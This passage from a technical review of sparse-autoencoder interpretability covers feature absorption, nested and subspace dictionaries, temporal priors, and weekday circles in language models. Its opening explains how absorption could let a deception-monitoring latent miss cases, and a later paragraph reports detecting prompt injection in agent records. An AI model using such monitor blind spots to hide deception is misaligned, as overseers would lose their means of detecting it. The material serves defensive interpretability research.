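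Suppose someone monitors a model with a latent that seems to respond to deception, and the dictionary also has a latent for fake invoices. If fake invoices always involve deception, training could move the deception direction into the invoice latent. The monitor would then miss fake invoices even though the model represents them as deceptive. Reading the passages that activate the deception latent most strongly would not reveal the problem, because those passages include only cases the latent detects. Measuring what it misses requires labelled examples of many kinds of deception. Nobody has shown that a deception latent fails in this way, but an inactive latent is only weak evidence that the model isn't being deceptive.

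Absorption could also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B name the wrong letter by switching off the correct letter's latent and switching on another letter's. In layers 7 to 9, this often worked with the best autoencoders, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Some of the failures may have occurred because the main latent was already inactive on those words, so switching it off did nothing.

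### A threshold for merging children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that a dictionary represents several child concepts only by their shared parent direction. For example, the dictionary might have a latent for fruit but none for apples, bananas or pears.

In their model, child i has the direction v + αrᵢ. The vector v is the shared parent direction, rᵢ is specific to the child, and α sets how distinct the children are. All the vectors v and rᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular. If k children are present, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their k specific directions. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active latent. Using one latent per child costs λk with no error. Using only the parent costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the missing specific parts. The two costs are equal when

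λk = λ + α²k, so λ = α²k/(k − 1)

Above this threshold, the parent alone gives a lower loss. With α = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 for two children to about 0.31 for five, because a single parent latent replaces more latents as k grows.

The formula doesn't explain why the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short". A token is only one word, so k = 1, and using the parent latent alone gives a loss of λ + α², which is never lower than the loss of λ from using the child's latent. Each child's latent in this model also already contains the parent direction v, just as latent 1085 contains part of "starts with S". The alternative to absorption in *HiPACE* is therefore close to what Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

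In all 30 settings with synthetic data, the threshold was within 5.3% of the point where the two strategies had equal loss. That check compared only the two strategies already in the formula, so it is weak evidence about what autoencoders learn. In trained TopK autoencoders, the change came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's specific parts, a mixture the formula doesn't include.

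The evidence from language models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that, among 50 word families in Pythia-160M, those with higher estimated thresholds would show less absorption. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and found +0.41. They traced much of this to the effect of family size on their measure, then developed a new measure based on how well decoder directions match parents and children. After finalizing this method, they tested it on unseen families and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Random groupings of words did not reproduce these results. But the new measure has been tried only on one small model, and adding parent or child directions to the model's activations had the same median effect on its output.

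### Nested dictionaries

The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka autoencoder reduce the incentive for holes. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Its loss adds up five reconstruction errors, one using the first 2,048 latents, one using the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the word without it. Leaving the parent latent off would still save an active latent in the full dictionary, but the smallest dictionary's reconstruction would then omit f₁, adding 1 to its squared error in the earlier example.

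At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It also needed only one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK spread the information over three. However, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a different training remedy, also reports less absorption for Matryoshka than for BatchTopK in several comparisons, including one of 3.6% against 19.1%.

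Dalili and Mahdavi's results for GPT-2 are much less favourable. The table gives full first-letter absorption for Matryoshka autoencoders and for their own subspace design:

| Decoder directions | Matryoshka, L0 60 | Matryoshka, L0 120 | Matryoshka, L0 240 | Subspace, L0 60 | Subspace, L0 120 | Subspace, L0 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 16.0% | 33.4% | 28.3% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 7.2% |
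| 24,576 | 19.3% | 35.0% | 46.6% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 49,152 | 17.9% | 27.8% | 36.8% | 17.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |

Matryoshka absorbed more than BatchTopK in six of the nine settings. Compared with TopK, it absorbed less at an L0 of 60 but more at 120 and 240. Bussmann and colleagues found an advantage for Matryoshka over a wide range of L0, so L0 alone doesn't explain why the two papers disagree. They also used different models, dictionary sizes and versions of the measure.

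Nesting also has a drawback, since the small inner dictionaries are prone to feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder row, as in f₁ − f₂, while hedging adds some of it.

The two errors can therefore cancel. Chanin and colleagues showed this with one parent, three children and an inner dictionary containing a single latent. With no weight on the inner dictionary's loss, the parent latent had holes, and with too much weight it mixed in the children. At a weight of 0.25, the latent was almost perfect. But different families of features can need different weights, so one weight can't always correct them all.

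*HiPACE* suggests another possible drawback of nesting. If nesting guarantees a parent latent, adding a child's specific part is worthwhile only when λ is below α², a lower threshold than without nesting. A Matryoshka autoencoder could therefore keep its general latents complete but drop specific detail more readily.

### Encoders that follow a hierarchy

Another option is to change how the encoder selects latents. Matching pursuit picks them one at a time, each based on what is left to explain, so it could in principle find a general feature first and the details afterwards. But it doesn't remove the incentive for absorption in the example of "short". The activation there is f₁ + f₂, and a latent that points exactly along that sum has a larger dot product with it than any other latent of the same length. Matching pursuit would select that latent first, leaving nothing for the "starts with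 S" latent to explain.

Hierarchical sparse coding, which Chanin and colleagues suggest as a direction for future work, allows a child latent to be active only if its parent is active too. "Short" would then use two latents whether or not their directions were merged, so merging would no longer reduce L0. However, the hierarchy has to be specified or learned during training. A simple tree would also give each latent only one parent, but "short" is both a word that starts with S and an adjective.

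### Subspace latents

Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder activates decoder directions in groups of six instead of separately. It had the lowest full absorption of the four designs in eight of the nine settings. On Mistral-7B, its full absorption was 4.4%, compared with 17.0% for a public ReLU autoencoder. Its advantage was less consistent for mean absorption, which also counts partial cases. With 49,152 directions and an L0 of 60, its mean absorption was 15.6%, compared with 10.6% for BatchTopK.

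Some of the improvement may come from how the first-letter test treats groups. It scores each of a group's six coordinates as if it were a latent, but unlike a latent, a coordinate normally becomes zero only when the whole group is off.

Mean absorption across the ten concept families was 23.9% with 24,576 directions and an L0 of 120, compared with 46.4% for Matryoshka, the best of the other methods. This test compared whole groups with individual latents, which gives the groups more directions to represent a family.

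Reconstruction was worse than with the other designs. On a scale where 0% means replacing GPT-2's activations with zeros and 100% means leaving them unchanged, predictions from the reconstructed activations scored 98.7%, compared with at least 99.6% for the others. Written descriptions also predicted the groups' activity less accurately (83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4%), perhaps because one group can represent several related things.

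The best group size depended on the concept. With 12,288 directions and an L0 of 30, reducing the size from six to two cut mean first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised absorption in the concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%.

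## Treating each token as independent of the text before it

Features can be correlated across tokens as well as within a single token. In a passage about Harry Potter, features for wizards and boarding schools may be present at many consecutive tokens. A standard sparse autoencoder can't use this continuity directly, because it encodes each token separately. *Priors in Time* derives the assumption that tokens are independent from the autoencoder's loss and compares it with language models' activations on running text.

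### The prior behind the loss

A prior gives the probability of each possible code before anyone has seen the activations. Bayes' rule combines it with the probability of the activations given the codes. For a text with T tokens:

P(z₁, …, z_T | x₁, …, x_T) ∝ P(x₁, …, x_T | z₁, …, z_T) · P(z₁, …, z_T)

The most probable codes maximize the right-hand side, so they also minimize its negative logarithm, which is a sum of two terms. Suppose that each activation is the decoder's output plus normally distributed noise with a variance of ½ in every dimension. The first term is then the squared error, up to a constant. The second corresponds to the sparsity penalty. A penalty of λR(z) summed over tokens therefore amounts to the prior

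P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) · exp(−λR(z₂)) · … · exp(−λR(z_T))

The sum over tokens has become a product with one factor per token, so the codes are independent across tokens. They also have the same distribution at every position because every factor is the same function. TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty, but *Priors in Time* treats their limits on active latents as an extra term inside each exponent and reaches the same conclusion.

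If a latent is active at 1% of tokens, this prior still gives it a 1% chance of being active immediately after a token where it was active. The number of active latents also has the same distribution at the 5th token as at the 500th. Even the priors of BatchTopK and JumpReLU therefore assume that the average number of active latents stays the same throughout a text.

### Measurements on running text

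A sparse autoencoder's prior implies that a sequence is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same at every position. Researchers tested this on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. They took the activations at position t in many texts, scaled each to length 1, and computed

dimension = 1 / average of (x · x′)²

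where x and x′ come from two different texts. If the activations are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, two of them match 1% of the time, so the average is 0.01 and the dimension is 100.

The estimated dimension rose steadily with token position in both models. For comparison, the researchers built a stationary surrogate by shuffling the positions within each text. Its estimated dimension stayed nearly constant, as expected, because shuffling makes every position a random sample from the whole text. The comparison shows that the rise depends on the order of the tokens and is not an artifact of the estimator.

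*Priors in Time* interprets the rise as a growing number of concepts per token, but the estimate counts directions used across all the texts. If each text had only one feature at position t, chosen from 100 equally common ones, the estimated dimension would still be 100. The rise could therefore also mean that texts become more different from one another as context accumulates. A fixed number of active latents would be a problem only under the first interpretation.

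The second measurement was the cosine similarity between a token's activation and that of each earlier token. The similarity depended on both the token's position in the text and its distance from the earlier token. Here the surrogate replaced each similarity with the average for that distance, which removes any effect of position.

Third, the researchers measured how much of each activation the preceding ones can reproduce, by projecting it onto the space spanned by those earlier activations. With 500 preceding tokens, the projection explained up to 80% of the variance. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would explain about 22% on average. A stricter comparison would use activations from 500 tokens of an unrelated text, because all of a model's activations may share some heavily used directions.

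### When nearby activations need different latents

*Priors in Time* also argues that allowing too few active latents can hide relationships between similar activations. Suppose the activations around some point vary in m independent directions, but only k latents may be active, with k smaller than m. If the same k latents were active throughout that region, every reconstruction would lie in a flat space of k dimensions, and the autoencoder could not reproduce the variation in the remaining directions. To keep the error low, it has to use different sets of latents for different points in the region, which the paper calls support switching.

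For example, if activations near (10, 10) vary in both coordinates and k = 1, a latent that points along the diagonal can reproduce (10, 10) and (10.5, 10.5) exactly. Its closest approximation to (10.5, 9.5) is (10, 10), with a squared error of 0.5. Reducing that error requires a different latent for (10.5, 9.5), which then shares no active latent with its neighbour (10, 10).

With a larger k, two sets of active latents can differ by one latent, so switching between them may still leave the codes similar. Within a very small region, switching may not be needed at all, because ignoring one direction adds almost no reconstruction error. The argument depends only on the limit on active latents, so it would apply equally to unrelated images. It becomes relevant to text if activations vary in more directions as context accumulates, and it may matter more for the curved representations discussed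 later.

### Separating what context predicts from what is new

As an alternative, the researchers designed Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

x ≈ Dz_p + Dz_n

An attention layer produces the predictable code z_p by comparing the current activation with earlier ones and taking a weighted average of their codes. The method then subtracts Dz_p from the activation and passes the remainder to an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder, which produces the novel code z_n. The sparsity limit applies only to z_n, so the prior assumes independence only for the part of the activation that the context doesn't explain. The researchers acknowledge that even this assumption may be wrong.

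Calling this part "predictable" is slightly inaccurate, because the current activation helps choose which earlier tokens to average. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as BatchTopK. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. The predictable part seems to contain a large component that changes little.

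The researchers compared the codes on three kinds of text, including 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear event boundaries and stories from an existing collection, TinyStories. They used the GPT-5 stories to check whether tokens from the same event had similar codes. For TinyStories, they split the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, then measured how closely the pattern of similarities between codes matched each part.

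The other test in the table used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to parse them wrongly. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb. The researchers compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", and measured the similarity between the codes for the verb and the subject. Each cell in that row gives the scores for the two sets of sentences.

| Similarity | TopK | BatchTopK | Novel code | Predictable code |
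|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the same event | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Tokens in different events | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| To slow changes in activations | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| To fast changes in activations | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Verb and subject, in the two sentence sets | 0.09 and 0.38 | 0.05 and 0.44 | −0.06 and 0.29 | 0.47 and 0.44 |

The story results clearly favour the predictable code, but the grammar results are harder to interpret. The researchers expected verb-subject similarity to be about equal in both sets, because a model that reads from left to right can't resolve the ambiguity before the object. The predictable code met this expectation, but it averages over earlier tokens, so a verb's code may resemble its subject's regardless of the grammar. The researchers also expected the verb to be more similar to the object than to the subject,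 and TopK met that expectation too, with verb-object similarities of 0.78 and 0.75.

The researchers took the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations with a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. They plotted each token's code in two dimensions and measured how much the path through a conversation winds. The predictable code scored about 2, while the standard autoencoders scored 25 to 30. Only the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, although the researchers had trained all the methods on the base model.

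In *Priors in Time*, the same measure for one story was 2.8 for the predictable code, 86.9 for TopK and 76.9 for the raw activations, so most of the winding in TopK's path was already in the model's activations. Averaging over earlier tokens smooths any path, so a running average of the raw activations would be a useful comparison for the predictable code.

An experiment that changed the model's behaviour by editing the predictable code gives stronger evidence that this code contains something the model uses. The researchers placed words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma a list of 500 words produced by a random walk between neighbours. Language models can infer such a grid from the list alone. For four of the nine positions, editing the predictable code changed Gemma's next-word predictions in the way the grid implied. Editing the codes of standard autoencoders had essentially no such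 effect.

### Two other ways to add continuity

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that the topic and meaning of a text change slowly while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level properties and train these to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. An additional loss trains the high-level codes of neighbouring tokens to be more similar to each other than to codes from elsewhere in the batch. Without that comparison, training could minimise the loss by giving every token the same high-level code. The conference version of *Priors in Time* also calls its method a Temporal SAE, but its design is different.

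On questions from MMLU, classifiers trained on these codes identified the subject and the particular question better than classifiers trained on standard codes, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one instead of the one just before it, the classifiers' accuracy on Pythia-160M rose by 0.11 for the particular question and fell by 0.10 for parts of speech.

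Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object to deciding in advance which latents should change slowly. Their method learns a persistence ρ between 0 and 1 for each latent. An ordinary BatchTopK encoder produces a value a for the current token, and the decoder uses a running average h:

h(t) = ρ · h(t − 1) + (1 − ρ) · a(t)

At ρ = 0, this is a standard autoencoder. At ρ = 0.9, a single activation of 10 adds 1 to h at that token and still contributes about 0.35 ten tokens later. Training raises ρ if carrying a latent's value forward helps reconstruct later activations.

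Most latents learned a low persistence, and a few learned a high one. On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 73% of the variance, the same as BatchTopK. The encoder activates about 20 values per token, but the running averages contain more than that. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 values, reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard autoencoders. The method adds about 16,000 parameters, compared with about a billion for the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis. Temporal Feature Analysis also reconstructed activations less accurately under the same training budget.

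The most persistent latents identified the subject of a passage nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels, but they were harder to explain individually. On Gemma, written descriptions of the most persistent 1% scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the least persistent half.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether persistence helps to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They ran records of agents' work through Gemma and trained a classifier on latents from the end of the untrusted text. When they applied it up to 350 tokens later, accuracy with standard codes fell towards chance, while the slow latents retained a clearer signal. Gemma only read the records and did not act as the agent, so the experiment did not test whether slow latents affect an agent's own actions.

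| Method | What it assumes about successive tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Codes are independent and have the same distribution at every position |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Only the part that context doesn't predict is independent |
| Temporal SAE (Bhalla and colleagues) | A preset share of the latents changes little between neighbouring tokens |
| Persistent SAE | Each latent's value fades at its own constant rate |

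### How much the prior matters in practice

An autoencoder can produce correlated codes for neighbouring tokens even if its prior treats them as independent. The encoder computes each code from the current activation, which already contains information from earlier tokens. If two neighbouring activations both contain a "Harry Potter" feature, reconstructing them accurately requires the corresponding latent to be active at both tokens. The penalty for activating a latent is the same whether or not it was active at the previous token, so the prior neither favours nor discourages continuity. The prior matters most when several codes reconstruct the activation about equally well.

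The story results show that standard codes are correlated over time. TopK codes had a similarity of 0.13 within events and 0.02 across them. They also reflected slow changes better than the novel code did (0.35 compared with 0.19). Standard autoencoders therefore capture some of the slowly changing information but mix it with the rest.

Adding continuity to the loss can also have little effect on how smooth the code is overall. Bhalla and colleagues measured how abruptly latents change, with lower scores meaning smoother codes. On Pythia-160M, their autoencoder and Matryoshka both scored 0.12, and BatchTopK scored 0.13. Within their autoencoder, the high-level latents were smoother than the low-level ones, scoring 0.09 and 0.17. This split may be hard to reproduce. When Luo and colleagues trained the same design on Pythia, the high-level group was less smooth, at 0.18 compared with 0.11,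 although their results on Gemma agreed with the original.

Luo and colleagues looked for continuity across tokens in standard BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. After a latent had been active, the model's activations at later tokens continued to point partly along its decoder direction. This effect faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. An autoencoder trained without any temporal assumption can therefore learn directions for properties that persist across tokens.

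Their next experiment suggests that the codes still miss some of this information. They added a weighted copy of an earlier token's code to the current one and measured the reconstruction error on new text. The error fell, but the improvement shrank as the distance between the tokens grew and disappeared when the earlier code came from a shuffled document. The weights were mostly positive, so the activations contained more of those earlier features than the standard code included.

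The small number of active latents may explain part of this. Suppose a topic is present at strength 0.5 at each of 100 tokens, and every token also has 20 stronger features, all in perpendicular directions. An autoencoder limited to 20 active latents per token (k = 20) leaves out the topic each time, adding 0.25 to the squared error per token and 25 over the passage. Either carrying one value forward between tokens or raising k to 21 would remove nearly all of that error. Luo and colleagues used an average of 20 active latents, far below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for Gemma 2 2B. Repeating the experiment with more active latents would show how much of the information is missing because the autoencoder treats tokens separately.

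The benefit of modelling time also depends on the task. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2026) introduces temporal crosscoders, which learn features across several token positions, and compares them with standard autoencoders and other temporal designs. The crosscoders did best on both synthetic tests but on only two of the four realistic ones. Their clearest advantage was in detecting backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. They detected it at a 40% higher rate than standard autoencoders.

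How well the independence assumption fits may also depend on the layer. Temporal Feature Analysis worked well about halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, but at about 81% of the model's depth, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next token. If so, the standard assumption may suit those layers better.

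## Whether the days of the week form a circle

A standard sparse autoencoder gives each latent one decoder direction, so it assumes that every feature is one-dimensional and varies only in strength. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from the days of the week. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. A circle spans two dimensions, so if the day of the week is a single feature, that feature is two-dimensional. But seven separate features would produce the same circle if their directions happened to be arranged around it in calendar order.

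### Features that do not come apart

Any two unrelated features make a two-dimensional one if someone considers them together, so a useful definition has to exclude such pairs. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of these conditions:

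- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature's values fall into two groups that never occur together, and b is always zero in one of the groups.

A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition under any rotation. A place's latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently. A dog's breed is reducible if each breed has its own axis, because a poodle has a value of zero on the beagle axis.

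A circle is irreducible. The point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0. The coordinates therefore depend on each other, however the axes are rotated. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so no sizeable group of the circle's points fits into one dimension.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. The first is based on the mutual information between the two coordinates, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They take its smallest value over all rotations. The second, the mixture index, is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature should have high mutual information and a low mixture index.

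### Circles among the decoder directions

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for multidimensional features. Two latents can describe every point on a circle, but only if both are active at nearly every point. The sparsity penalty favours more latents, each active on one part of the circle. Neighbouring latents then have similar decoder directions, so a cluster of similar directions may represent one multidimensional feature.

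To look for these features, they cluster the decoder directions by cosine similarity. They then run the model's activations through the autoencoder, setting every latent outside a given cluster to zero. They plot the resulting partial reconstructions along their principal components, the directions of greatest variation. On synthetic data containing two circles in perpendicular planes, the clusters matched the two planes exactly.

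Researchers grouped about 25,000 latents from GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly half of the clusters. Three showed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, which also set the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of two measures, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

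The researchers also inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters in Mistral 7B and again found circles for days and months. Tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. The researchers found no other clearly irreducible features there, and they don't know whether that is because few exist or because their method missed them.

### Calendar arithmetic

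A model may not use a circle that appears in a plot. To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, even though it has circles for both weekdays and months.

They then changed the starting day inside the model. They used a linear probe to locate the circle in the activation at the weekday token, and moved the activation to another day's position on it. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, so that the model couldn't recover the original day from the rest of the activation. In the early layers of both Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt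 about the other day.

The effect is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative number means the model gave the new answer the higher logit. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 with a circle fitted to these prompts and −2.01 with the plane found from the autoencoder's cluster. But the cluster's plane carried over better to other layers. At layer 6, it gave −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 gave 0.03.

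These results show that the plane contains the information about the day that the model uses. At layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to a grid of other positions in the plane, at many angles and distances from the centre, and recorded which day the model scored highest as its answer. They concluded that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle. Because they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position, this doesn't show that an angle falling between those of two days has a meaning of its own. Seven discrete states, each covering a range of angles, could give the same result.

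*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that a later Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't do calendar arithmetic by moving around the circle. When asked "what is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 at layer 18, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into ordinary sums, the model never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches.

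The circle for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. The sum also had circular components, but they repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 7 or 12. The weekday circle may therefore store the day without being used to calculate it.

### Linear but not one-dimensional

Whether a circle contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah responds to the work on circles by separating two claims that *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly. Linear behavior requires that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature is a scaled-up version of the same vector.

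A circular feature can satisfy both requirements for linear behaviour:

x = a(cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂) + other features

Here u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions, θ sets which day it is, and a sets how strongly the day is present. For any fixed θ, the expression in brackets is an ordinary direction, and changing a moves the activation along a ray from the origin. GPT-2's cone roughly fits this description. By contrast, the earlier example of three concepts at u, 2u and 3u needs only one dimension but isn't linear in this sense, because changing the magnitude changes the concept.

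Olah considers linear behaviour the more important of the two claims. Most interpretability research could adapt to multidimensional features, but if features did not add or scale linearly, basic questions would reopen, such as how to think about a model's weights. Linear probes and steering vectors would still work on a circular feature, since "Tuesday" would still have a direction. Engels and colleagues agree with this distinction and call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

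A continuous circle has infinitely many rays, and nothing singles out seven of them as the features. Olah therefore proposes continuity as a reason to treat a shape as one multidimensional feature instead of a collection of one-dimensional ones. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that it represents the days continuously.

### A ring or seven spokes

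The measures of irreducibility do little to settle whether the days of the week form a circle. A short calculation gives a mixture index of about 0.22 for points spread evenly around a circle and 0.29 for seven isolated points at equal distances. By the exact definition, the seven points would be reducible, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the values.

To test whether the circle is continuous, Engels and colleagues used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday, as expected for a continuous circle.

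In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the question, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the days behave like seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They fitted a smooth closed curve, the ring, through the average activations of the seven days. They then measured sensitivity, or how much a small change to the layer 2 activation changes the layer 28 activation. Earlier studies had found that models tend to be less sensitive around activations that occur in practice than in the gaps between them.

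The sensitivity map had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days.

| Model | Sensitivity between days relative to sensitivity at days, for changes along the ring | The same ratio for changes in all directions |
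|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong for movement along the ring, weak overall and almost absent in GPT-2 XL. The models' vocabularies also contain a separate name for each day, which could produce steps in the output. Removing those names from the output weakened the pattern, but the seven peaks remained. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations.

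Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the ring, so if the ring represented time continuously, the midnight between two days should be more than 20 degrees from each. The hour shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees in sentences such as "It was 11 pm on Monday". These shifts were in the expected direction, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

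Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the small shift within the plane. In prompts that call for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday activation halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a separate direction for early and late moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, but mostly in a different direction from the one Engels and colleagues' test suggested.

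Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tried sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the pair of days and the degree of confidence. As the two days became equally likely, activations moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring rather than around the ring towards the other day. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The result is less clear for adjacent days, because their spokes are too close together for the two groups to separate cleanly.

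### What natural text puts between the days

These tests cover only two possible meanings of the gaps. To look for others, Gupta and colleagues examined 32,799 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. The gaps did not look empty at first, because activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

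To find out what caused the spread, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without changing their arrangement. The text also evidently causes little rotation around the ring, because subtracting the average would not have removed a rotation.

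Every excerpt in this test ended in the name of a day, so the test could not detect other words that lie between the days. Engels and colleagues found a possible example in Mistral, where "weekend" tokens fall between Saturday and Sunday. This suggests that at least one position between two days can have a meaning, though one extra point is not enough to show a continuous ring.

### Steering near the input and near the output

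Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues had studied the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), and found smooth changes rather than the steps that Gupta and colleagues found. They fitted a curve through the model's representations of the seven days. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answer gradually through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas moving in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

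They scored each path by how far the model's outputs deviated from a second curve, fitted through its normal output distributions for the seven days. The total deviation was 0.34 for paths along the activation curve and 0.93 for straight lines. When they searched for activations that would produce outputs along the second curve, the resulting path also bent towards the activation curve.

The comparison with straight-line steering was not entirely even, because steering along the curve changed only 64 dimensions of the prompt's activation, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. The second curve was also interpolated between seven average outputs, so staying close to it doesn't show that the model produces the intermediate outputs without intervention.

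The main reason for the different results is where each group intervened:

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" | Sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." |
| Place of steering | Last token, layer 28 | Weekday token, layer 2 |
| What the activation represents there | The answer the model is about to give | The day just mentioned |
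| Probability that the next token is a day | 74% | 2% |
| Change in output along the curve | Smooth | In steps |

The prompts alone don't explain the difference. When Gupta and colleagues used Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, steering the weekday token at layer 2 still produced steps, and steering the answer at layer 28 produced smooth changes. They attribute this to depth, because activations near the output translate fairly directly into logits, while an earlier change passes through many layers that can amplify or suppress it.

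Smooth changes near the output are weak evidence of continuity. Suppose moving from Monday to Tuesday steadily lowers Monday's logit from 4 to 0 and raises Tuesday's from 0 to 4. If no other day matters, the probability of Tuesday rises from 2% at the start to 12% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway, 88% at three quarters and 98% at the end. The output changes smoothly even if the model never produces an activation between the two days on its own.

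The steps seen after steering at layer 2 are also inconclusive, because later layers could round a continuous position to the nearest day. The experiments with time of day and natural text are therefore stronger evidence against a continuous ring than the steps are.

The two groups' findings on uncertainty are compatible, because in both studies uncertainty changed something other than the position around the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues made weekday questions harder for Llama 3.1 70B by asking about larger numbers of days. The activations for harder questions formed separate circles, and steering around one of these circles gave less certain answers.

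### What each reading means for a dictionary

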